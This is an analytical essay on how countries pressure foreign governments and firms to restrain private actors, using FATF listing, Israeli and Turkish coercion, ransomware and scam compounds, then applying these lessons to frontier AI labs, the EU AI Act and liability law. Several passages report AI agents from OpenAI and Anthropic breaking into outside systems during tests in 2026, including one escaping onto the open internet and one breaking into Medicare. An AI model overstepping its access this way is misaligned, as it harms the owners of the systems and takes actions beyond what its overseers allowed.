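The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, cannot fine anyone. It puts pressure on countries with serious failings by publishing lists of them, which lead banks to treat customers there as risky. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF paper that being on the milder "grey list" reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. By June 2024 the task force had publicly identified 108 countries and territories, and 84 of them had reformed enough to be removed from its lists.

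Those figures alone don't prove that listing caused the reforms. In a 2019 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Julia Morse tested this by comparing listed countries with unlisted ones whose evaluations were bad enough to qualify them for listing. She found that the listed countries brought their criminal law on terrorist financing up to standard sooner, and she attributes much of the effect to pressure from banks and investors. Thailand, for example, was moved to a harsher list in February 2012, had passed a new law by early 2013, and was off the list that June. Passing a law is easier than enforcing it, though. The task force has also never listed the United States, despite failing it in 2016 on the transparency of company ownership.

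### What would work on an AI haven

Access to chips is the closest equivalent in AI to access to the banking system. Most countries cannot build a frontier data centre without Nvidia's chips, just as they cannot trade easily without dollars. Governments could publish a list of countries that fail to supervise large training runs, and tell chipmakers to treat customers there as high-risk. Banks pay attention to the Financial Action Task Force's lists partly because their own regulators fine them for careless dealings. Chipmakers would need a similar incentive to screen out unsafe customers, which American rules have so far created only for Chinese customers.

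States can regulate foreign labs through market access, much as they regulate foreign ships through port inspection. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so a lab can't escape it by moving its headquarters to Singapore. But every merchant ship eventually has to enter a port, while a lab can keep its most dangerous model for its own researchers. The OpenAI model that broke into Medicare, for example, was not a product. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, there is also no longer a point at which regulators can inspect them.

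A cloud company can suspend a customer much as a bank freezes an account. This could work quickly against a small lab that had fled to a haven. It wouldn't work against a company like Google, which owns its data centres.

Nobody has yet built an AI version of the minimum tax, but one could work in a similar way. If a haven did not test a lab's models, the parent company's home country would test them and charge the lab for it. If the home country did not, the countries where the lab sold the models would. The haven would then have little to offer. However, the tests would have to happen before a model escaped, because they would be useless afterward, whereas a government can collect a tax a year late and lose almost nothing.

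These systems can also fail often and still be useful. Port inspectors can miss some bad ships every year and still make the sea safer, but a country that fears a catastrophe from a single training run can't accept many misses. All three systems also put most of their pressure on small countries, but the frontier labs are in the United States, China and Britain. Governments could probably use these methods to keep a frontier lab out of Bermuda, but could do very little with them about one in California.

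## How governments respond when they are held responsible for private actors

A government under pressure to stop a domestic firm has to weigh the threat against what it would lose by giving in. Suppose a rival threatens to inflict a loss, L, on a country unless it halts a lab's project. If the project continues, the rival carries out the threat with probability p. If the project stops, the rival may still carry it out, with probability f, because it doubts that the work has ended or because it wanted to weaken the country anyway. An order to the lab to stop succeeds with probability k. Giving the order harms the government by an amount C, which includes lost revenue, angry voters and falling behind competitors.

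A government that does nothing expects to lose pL. A government that gives the order pays C, and then expects to lose fL if the order works and pL if it fails, which comes to C + kfL + (1 − k)pL. It is therefore better off restraining the lab only when

k(p − f)L > C

If L is $400 billion, C is $120 billion, p is 0.5 and f is zero, an order with a 90 percent chance of working saves the government $180 billion in expected losses, so the government complies. At a 50 percent chance, the order saves only $100 billion and the government refuses. If f is 0.2 instead, even an order with a 90 percent chance of working saves only $108 billion, so the government refuses. A government certain that its lab would obey would save $120 billion, exactly what the order costs.

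A government may be unwilling to act because it lacks the capacity to enforce its orders or because it doubts that compliance will bring relief. A foreign ministry that receives a refusal may not be able to tell which is the reason. The ministry would do better to help the other government enforce its order, or to convince it that relief will follow, than to threaten a bigger loss, as it may be tempted to do.

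The formula assumes that the rival punishes a government that honestly tries and fails as harshly as one that refuses to try. The law of due diligence treats honest failure less harshly. If the rival excused any government that tried, k would drop out of the formula, and even the government with a 50 percent chance of success would give the order. But a government could then escape punishment by pretending to try, which costs much less than $120 billion.

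### Israel and its neighbours

The best evidence on this kind of pressure concerns armed groups. In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), the political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili studied seventy years of Israeli threats and attacks meant to make Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority act against such groups. They conclude that the strategy can succeed only against a fairly strong regime. The regime must be united enough to decide that Israeli attacks are worse than a fight with the group, and must have the police and the authority to win that fight.

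Egypt is Pearlman and Atzili's clearest example. In the early 1950s, Palestinians were crossing into Israel from Egyptian-held Gaza, sometimes to attack soldiers or civilians, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. In their account, both King Farouk and the officers who overthrew him wanted to stop the crossings but could not police Gaza. The Suez War of 1956 left President Nasser stronger at home and more wary of the Israeli army, and Egypt then prevented the attacks.

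*Not in your backyard* (Fraiman 2010) gives a different account, in which Egypt actively supported the Palestinian fighters in the 1950s and mostly withdrew that support after the war, so its goals changed more than its abilities. Each account may be right about different years. UN peacekeepers also patrolled the border from 1957 to 1967, so it is hard to know how much Egypt contributed to the calm.

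Fraiman thinks outsiders are too quick to assume that a government can't act. Jordan had limited resources but expelled the Palestinian fighters in the early 1970s, and Pakistan's offensive against militants in the Swat valley surprised many people who had thought its army incapable of one. Fraiman's 2014 doctoral thesis compares Israeli pressure on Jordan with Turkish pressure on Syria and on Iraqi Kurdistan over the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. She found that pressure sometimes worked and sometimes backfired, depending on how much the host stood to lose by acting.

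Syria had sheltered the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, for nearly two decades while denying it. In October 1998, Turkey moved troops to the border and threatened war. Within weeks, Syria expelled Öcalan and signed an agreement banning the PKK. Turkey had demanded something the Syrian government could easily do, and had made clear what would happen if it refused.

Lebanon was a weak state and did not control Hezbollah. In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers, and Israel bombed Lebanon while demanding that its government take responsibility. When a minister asked the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly answered that this was "not my business". The war killed 165 Israelis. Pearlman and Atzili point out that Hezbollah had been killing about four Israelis a year, so killing as many would have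 taken it some forty years.

That comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, because the death rate might have changed without a war. The border also stayed mostly quiet until 2023, and some Israelis credit the war for this. But if those Israelis are right, Israel deterred Hezbollah directly, and the Lebanese government still had not restrained the group. A more general difficulty with Pearlman and Atzili's theory is that a strong regime is easiest to recognise after it has succeeded.

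Punishing a weak host might persuade it to act, but it can also damage the host's ability to do so. The political scientist David Carter called this the compellence dilemma in a 2015 article. Suppose the rival in the earlier example raises the threatened loss from $400 billion to $500 billion, but the sanctions it imposes to show that it is serious cut k from 0.5 to 0.4. The order still saves the government $100 billion, so the government still refuses.

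Governments that host terrorist groups sometimes seem to cooperate secretly with the countries those groups target. Carter found in *A blessing or a curse?* that a target country is more likely to eliminate a group by force if a state sponsor gives the group a safe haven. One possible reason is that the host would rather reveal the group's location than have another country bomb its territory.

### Sanctions and aid

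Sanctions have a poor record against hosts of terrorist groups. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues, 2016) counts 25 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which a government threatened such a host with sanctions. Governments imposed sanctions in 15 of these cases and got a good result in four, each time after also threatening or using military force.

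Policy analysts usually advise governments to punish states that sponsor terrorists and to help states that merely host them. Bapat and colleagues show that this gives every sponsor a reason to pose as a helpless host. Other governments then have to guess which states are sponsors, partly from how capable each state looks. They spare very weak states, which probably could not sponsor anyone, and strong ones, whose trade is too valuable to lose. States in the middle, such as Syria and Pakistan, are most likely to face sanctions.

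American sanctions against 85 countries between 1970 and 2005 fit this pattern. The number of attacks on American interests in a country made no significant difference to the sanctions. However, the data include sanctions that the United States imposed for any reason, and they leave out the major powers. They suggest that governments may punish whoever is convenient, but they are only weak evidence of how the United States would treat China.

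American military aid can pay a host government to fight terrorist groups, but the government has little reason to defeat them if the aid would then end. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent*, derived this result from a game-theoretic model and found support for it in data on terrorism from 1997 to 2006. The aid still helped keep the groups out of power by discouraging hosts from making deals with them.

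The result also depends on a country's other enemies. Boutton's *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, And Incentives For Counterterrorism Cooperation* (2014) found that American aid can help reduce terrorist activity in countries without a rival state, but increases it in countries with one. A government that fears its neighbour may use the money to counter that neighbour instead. Political Violence at Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) contrasts two recipients, Indonesia and Yemen. Indonesia had almost eliminated the threat to other countries from its territory, while al-Qaeda's local branch controlled nearly all of southern Yemen.

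The same could happen with AI if a worried country paid another by the month to pause its labs, because the recipient would have a reason to prolong the danger and the negotiations. It would be safer to pay for a particular result, such as cancelling one training run and letting inspectors confirm it.

### The Taliban's promise at Doha

In an agreement signed in Doha on 29 February 2020, the United States promised to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan within 14 months, and the Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda and other groups from using the country to threaten the United States and its allies. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and the last American troops left that month.

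On 31 July 2022 an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in central Kabul. American officials said that senior Taliban figures had known he was there. The Taliban denied knowing, and each side accused the other of breaking the Doha agreement.

But the Taliban have fought the Afghan branch of Islamic State, which wants to overthrow them. In 2023 American officials said the Taliban had killed the man who planned the bombing of Kabul airport during the withdrawal. Islamic State was the Taliban's own enemy, whereas they would have had to betray an old ally to act against al-Qaeda.

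The United States had also given up most of its leverage by leaving Afghanistan. It still held about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves, but it had already frozen them when the Taliban took power. It was not clear that the United States would have released the money if the Taliban had handed over al-Zawahiri, so f was close to p in the formula.

### Russia and the ransomware gangs

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. On 16 June 2021, a month after the Colonial Pipeline attack, President Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that attackers should leave alone. On 2 July REvil, another Russian-speaking gang, attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin a week later to say he expected Russia to act.

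On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 members of REvil at America's request. An American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia was massing troops near Ukraine at the time, and it may have meant the arrests to remind America of the benefits of cooperation. Russia invaded in February, and the two governments soon stopped working together on cybercrime.

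Russian prosecutors charged the men over stolen payment card data, not for extorting American companies. Four received sentences of four and a half to six years in October 2024. Another four received five years in June 2025 but went free because they had already spent about that long in custody. Victims worldwide paid ransomware gangs more than $1 billion in 2023, a record at the time, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis.

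The arrests showed that Russia could find the hackers when it wanted to. After the invasion of Ukraine, it had almost no reason to, since Western countries would keep their sanctions whatever it did about hackers. The Biden administration was right to try diplomacy in 2021, but its threat could work only while relations with Russia could still get worse.

### Scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar

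In Cambodia and Myanmar, criminal gangs run guarded compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people abroad. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that these scams earned more than $12.5 billion a year in Cambodia, about half the size of the country's formal economy. That makes it very expensive for Cambodia to really restrain the gangs. Amnesty International identified 53 compounds in Cambodia in June 2025 and reported that some had kept operating after police raids.

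Foreign pressure increased sharply that October. American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group and an adviser to the country's leaders, with running compounds that used forced labour. They also sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin, and the United States and Britain put sanctions on his network. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. South Korea sent officials to Phnom Penh after a Korean student was found dead near a compound, with signs of torture.

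In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. Thousands of workers left compounds around the country that month. These were substantial steps, but Cambodia chose which foreign government to satisfy. Sending Chen to China, its main backer, kept a man who knew a lot about Cambodia's politicians out of an American court.

Myanmar's government does not fully control the areas where many of the country's scam compounds stand. Those near the Thai border operate under a Karen militia that the army made an official border guard force in 2010. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to the area, and the militia released about 7,000 workers within weeks, but some compounds kept growing. In October the army raided KK Park, one of the largest, and began demolishing its buildings.

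China achieved more in northern Myanmar by targeting the people in charge. In late 2023 it issued arrest warrants for members of the families that ran the scam business near its border, and it appears to have tolerated a rebel offensive that drove them out. Local authorities handed over tens of thousands of suspects. In January 2026 China executed 11 people connected with one of the families. Few countries have that much influence over a neighbour, and China has no such influence over the United States.

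### How the responses compare

Some governments respond by absorbing the private actor. In November 2016 Iraq passed a law that brought dozens of militias, several backed by Iran, into its armed forces. American officials pressed Baghdad to control them, but some kept attacking American bases while their members drew state salaries. The law made it easier to attribute the militias' conduct to the state but didn't give the government much more control over them.

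| Response | Example | What made it attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Real restraint | Syria expels Öcalan, 1998 | The demand was easy to meet and the threat of war was believable |
| Token arrests | Russia detains REvil members, 2022 | Arrests were cheap and easy to abandon |
| Denial | The Taliban on al-Zawahiri, 2022 | An admission would have meant a broken promise |
| Defiance | Russia on ransomware after invading Ukraine | Sanctions would continue whatever it did |
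| Bargaining for payment | Hosts that rely on American military aid | The aid might end with the problem |
| State control | Iraq absorbs its militias, 2016 | The government avoided a fight with them |

Governments often combine several of these responses or move from one to another. Arrests and new laws are easy to announce, so an outsider can check whether a government has really restrained a private actor by watching what that actor does next. A country worried about a lab should therefore ask to see what the lab's computers are doing, and not settle for the dismissal of an executive.

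### Why governments doubt assurances

*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion*, helps to explain why governments defy threats they believe. Pauly examined attempts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear weapons programmes. He found that these attempts stalled more often because the target doubted that complying would bring relief than because it doubted the threat.

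A government may resist a threat because it doubts that giving in will spare it punishment. The threatening state may want several things at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders thought that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because other countries also wanted an end to apartheid. An ally or a domestic faction may also carry out the punishment even if the leader who made the threat is satisfied. A concession can also reveal secrets that lead to further demands. Iraq in the 1990s tried to admit only what it thought its opponents already knew, and stopped making concessions once Saddam Hussein decided that nothing would end the sanctions.

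Governments have sometimes overcome these problems. The United States and Britain reassured Libya in 2003 partly by showing how much they already knew about its programme. Iran accepted limits in 2015 after the Obama administration separated the nuclear dispute from its complaints about missiles and foreign policy. But a government asked to shut down its best AI lab would probably remember that the United States left that agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

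### How Beijing answered complaints about its labs

The United States has already held the Chinese government partly responsible for private labs copying American models, though not for labs building dangerous ones. The alleged copying was done by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of this in February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

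On 23 April the White House published a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill to list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Lawfare reports that the United States also sent Beijing a formal diplomatic complaint. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander" and, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), objected to "unjustified suppression".

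In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency issued an advisory on distillation that accused six Chinese firms. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as unfounded, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. On 9 September a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed using it on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese firms, but also offered to discuss AI in talks the two presidents had agreed to hold.

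China's response combined denial, defiance and an offer to negotiate. The commerce ministry said there was nothing wrong with distilling American models, but did not claim that Chinese labs never do it. Beijing is not known to have punished a lab for the practice or promised to stop it.

This answer was predictable because distillation helps Chinese labs catch up, and Lawfare expects them to remain fully committed to it. Restraining the labs would also have amounted to an admission, and would have brought China little relief, since the United States restricted chip exports long before it complained about distillation. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls in the name of distillation. Chinese officials who believe this, fairly or not, have no reason to make concessions.

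The episode is a limited guide to how China would respond to complaints about a dangerous system. Copying an American model threatens American profits more than anyone's survival, and China probably broke no obligation by allowing it. The United States threatened fairly modest penalties. If China were warned that one of its labs was about to lose control of a model, it would have its own reasons to act, because the model could do as much harm in China as abroad.

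### Restraint or nationalisation

The United States and China would probably give way on small demands. An American president could require labs to keep test models off the open internet without giving up much, and China could do the same within days. Either government would be less likely to abandon a bid for superintelligence, because the threat itself would raise its estimate of what the project is worth. If a rival is prepared to risk war over a training run, it must think the result could be decisive. Suppose this convinces the threatened government that C, the value of what it would give up, is $400 billion rather than $120 billion. Even if the rival then doubles the threatened loss to $800 billion, and an order to stop the project has a 90 percent chance of working, the order saves only $360 billion and the government refuses.

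The United States and China would also have somewhat different reasons for refusing. China can stop a large training run, so it would mainly doubt that the United States would leave it alone afterwards. An American president would have the same doubt about China, but would also have uncertain legal authority and face opposition from a powerful industry.

A superpower has restrained another actor in response to a rival's threat before. In October 1973 Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army, and the Soviet Union warned that it might intervene. The United States put its forces on alert, but it also pressed Israel to stop. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) counts this as a Soviet success. However, Israel depended on American weapons, and halting its army did not require the United States to give up anything comparable to a lead in AI.

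One-sided pressure over a project this valuable would therefore be more likely to tighten state control of the labs than to stop them. A government that expected sabotage would want to guard the data centres, vet the staff and keep the research secret, and it could do much of this through contracts and security rules. The United States might go further and fully nationalise its labs after an actual attack. China has less need to do so because its officials can already direct its labs. In either country, state control would make a halt easier to enforce, which would raise k, but it would also give officials and generals a stake in the project.

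A halt would be much easier to accept if both countries stopped, because much of the cost of restraint, C, comes from the fear that the other side will pull ahead. If a verified pause by the rival cut C from $120 billion to $40 billion, an order with a 50 percent chance of working would be worth giving even with f at 0.2, because it would save $60 billion. The threatened loss would still be $400 billion, which was not enough to persuade that government before.

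## Pressing firms and executives directly instead of their governments

A country that expects another government to refuse its demands can try to penalize the company directly for continuing its project. Australia did something similar when its prime minister called Sam Altman instead of the White House. A frontier lab needs customers, chips and banks, many of them abroad. It cannot impose tariffs in response to a fine, though its government can.

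### Market access and fines

Any country can make foreign firms follow its rules as a condition of selling there. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later with small concessions to the regulator, adding an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training.

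The method works badly on a firm with little to lose. When the same authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, in January 2025, it replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, has ignored about €100 million in fines from regulators in four EU countries.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers, which the European Commission has held since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that these powers escalate. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents, then have independent experts evaluate a model, and finally ask the company to change or withdraw it.

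Lawyers disagree about how strong the last power is. Barry Scannell, an Irish lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says the AI Office cannot keep models off the European market and can at most impose fines. According to the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the Commission "may request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model (*Article 93*). A company that refuses, or withholds information, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Article 101*). Scannell is roughly right, since a lab could refuse the request and pay the fine. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion. Most companies would change a product to avoid a fine that size, but a company that expected superintelligence to make it the richest in history might not give up the project.

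So far the Act has mainly produced information and modest changes to products. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will put a hidden watermark in their text to comply with it. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic were already in talks with it about their agents' break-ins, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

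The Commission made its first formal move in August, when it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the break-ins, but Euronews reported that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

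Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying on the record that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months is not slow for a new regulator, but it is about twice as long as a 60-day warning of a training run. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, and Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Office is adding 38.

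### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The labs' best defence is that the break-ins happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act, which the legal archive ETO AGORA reproduces, exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Commission has three possible answers.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an agent's escape onto the open internet does not qualify. The argument that the German wiki case was real-world testing would be stronger if OpenAI had given those agents internet access on purpose.

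The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. Its guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives this some support. It says that a company can generally use a model for purely internal processes without placing it on the market, but not if the model poses systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) also argues that the Act covers much internal use. However, the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union", so an American lab might avoid it by running its tests in Texas.

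The third answer seems the strongest. Pistillo notes that once the Act covers a model, the company must have managed the model's risks throughout its life, including during development before release. If a company sells a model in Europe, the Commission can therefore ask what happened while the company was testing it. This doesn't help with a model that the company never sells.

A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work on a product. A commercial lab testing a forthcoming model is mostly working on a product, and if the model got out, the conditions were not well controlled.

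Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was not enough for legal certainty. He is right, and other countries could avoid the problem by covering internal use in their laws from the start, as California did in SB 53.

### Trade blacklists and chip cut-offs

A government that controls something a company cannot replace can act much faster. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. The department lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the US government. President Trump had softened the penalty after Xi Jinping asked him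 to.

Blacklists work less well once the target has had time to adapt. The United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019 and later cut it off from chips made with American technology anywhere in the world. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. By August 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, and it has since become China's main alternative to Nvidia. The United States added Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, to the same blacklist in January 2025, but Zhipu kept releasing competitive models and listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later.

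Few countries can use this instrument. The United States can, and so can the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply chips or the machines that make them. China could do something similar to American firms by withholding rare earth metals. A country like Brazil or Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold.

### Sanctions and charges against executives

Sanctions on a person usually freeze their assets and forbid dealings with them. American sanctions have by far the widest effect, because banks and technology companies everywhere depend on the United States. After the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court in 2025, one of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, said that American companies had closed his accounts and cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The court still did not withdraw the arrest warrants for Israeli leaders that had provoked the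 sanctions.

Other countries' sanctions are often symbolic. In December 2025 China froze any assets that ten American defence executives held in China and barred them from the country. They included Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, which sells weapons to Taiwan and so had little reason to expect Chinese customers.

Criminal charges can change a company's conduct quickly if the police can arrest someone who runs it. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, and judges placed him under formal investigation for complicity in crimes committed on the app. A month later Telegram said it would give the authorities suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses in response to valid legal requests. If Durov had stayed in Dubai, a French warrant would have done little more than limit his travel. Most countries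 extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and American law probably doesn't criminalize what the AI labs did in 2026.

### Prosecuting or suing after an AI agent's break-in

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, says it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the labs intended their agents' intrusions. Another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. But this Act punishes reckless damage only when the intruder got in intentionally, so prosecutors using it would still have to show that the company intended the intrusion.

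The government does not seem eager to prosecute. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would pursue people who built models to commit crimes, which would exclude all the known cases. But the labs' position weakens with each incident, because a company that repeats a test after its agents have broken into someone's systems can hardly call the next break-in unforeseeable, even though foreseeing a crime is not the same as intending it.

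A civil suit can succeed without proof of intent. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a model that writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They think existing American law might well make a careless developer pay. They also describe the limits of such suits. The victim has to trace the harm to the developer, a judgment can take years, and no company can pay more than it owns. The threat of damages therefore gives a lab little extra reason to avoid a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets.

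Victims may also prefer not to sue, which leaves the courts with no case to decide. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, and adds that Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately.

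A foreign government can sue in American courts, but the law there may protect the company. Mexico sued American gunmakers in 2021 for about $10 billion, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim under a 2005 law that protects gunmakers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. AI labs have no similar protection. Tucker reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the labs were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it.

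Several proposals would make cases against AI labs easier to win.

- **Strict liability.** The law professor Gabriel Weil would treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals, so that developers pay for any harm, however careful they were. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) applies this only to disasters, such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. It would not allow a developer to argue that the AI "acted on its own".
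- **Treating the AI as an employee.** American companies can already be guilty of crimes their employees commit at work. Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, would extend this to AI systems that a company controls and benefits from.
- **A crime of failing to prevent harm.** Slabe would convict a company whose AI system caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The model is a British law of 2023 on failing to prevent fraud. The crime would cover systems that a company uses only internally.

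Diamantis's proposal resembles attribution in the law of state responsibility, and Slabe's resembles due diligence. Slabe's seems better for deterring break-ins like those in 2026, because it rewards careful testing and does not require anyone to prove what a model or its makers intended. Weil's proposal would help victims more. The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably not have applied to any of the 2026 break-ins, none of which caused a disaster.

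A country outside the United States could also pass Slabe's law and apply it to harm on its own territory. It could then fine the lab's local subsidiary, if there was one.

### When home governments retaliate

Pressing a company directly can still draw its government into the dispute. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under its rules for online platforms. Less than three weeks later the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of censoring Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the rules.

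The EU can withstand retaliation better than most governments. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, most of them American. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

China has retaliated more severely. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China stopped exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in its Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of them, and the Dutch government suspended its control in November. China has also retaliated against individuals. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. China denied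 any connection, but released them in September 2021, on the day Meng was allowed to fly home.

A home government does not protect every company equally. The Trump administration fought Anthropic in court and took its best models offline in June, so it might not start a trade war over an EU fine on Anthropic. It would be more likely to start one for a company it liked, or if it saw the fine as an attack on American AI in general. A government that shields a lab like this will also find it harder to argue later that it knew nothing about the lab's conduct.

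### Staff are civilians

The engineers and executives of a commercial lab are civilians, so even in a war nobody may attack them except while they take a direct part in the fighting. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross issued guidance saying that designing weapons does not generally count as direct participation, although some of the experts it consulted were unsure about people as valuable as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. An engineer who helped an army run a cyberattack could lose this protection for as long as the work lasted, but one who trained a general-purpose model would not.

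In peacetime, killing a lab's employees would be murder and would violate their right to life. Governments have nevertheless done similar things. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, some of them at home with their families.

Threats of violence differ in kind from sanctions. A sanction or a criminal charge rests on a published law, the person can challenge it before a court or an agency, and the government can lift it if the company changes course. A death threat has none of these features and is itself a crime. It would also give the home government a strong reason to defend the project and hide the staff, and it would not remove knowledge that thousands of people share. Criminal charges can come close to such threats when the courts are not independent, as Kovrig and Spavor found.

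### Choosing between the firm and its government

| | Pressing the firm | Pressing its home government |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days if the firm agrees or loses a vital supplier, years if it fights a fine or lawsuit | Days to stop a release, often months or more if a halt needs a new law |
| Precision | Can target one lab or even one model, though blacklists also hurt suppliers | Broad sanctions hurt people with no link to the lab |
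| Leverage over a firm with no local business | Weak, unless the country controls chips, cloud services or banking | Depends on relations between the two states |
| Risk of escalation | Low for fines, higher for arrests and chip bans | Highest if the threat includes sabotage or force |
| Effect on the home government | It may stay out, shield the firm or retaliate | It has to choose, and may tighten its own control of the lab |

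Pressure on the company is usually enough when meeting the demand would hurt it far less than losing the market or supplier at stake. A lab will probably agree to keep test agents off the live internet, report break-ins promptly, pay for repairs or add safeguards to a product. Its government may be glad to stay out of the matter.

Only a government can reliably stop a large training run. A lab that stopped alone would expect its competitors to carry on, and no foreign regulator can promise that they will stop too. The law may also prevent a lab from cooperating. While the Commerce Department's June order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, Anthropic could not lawfully have let European inspectors test them. And a lab that works secretly for its own military will not open its records to a foreign regulator, however large the fine.

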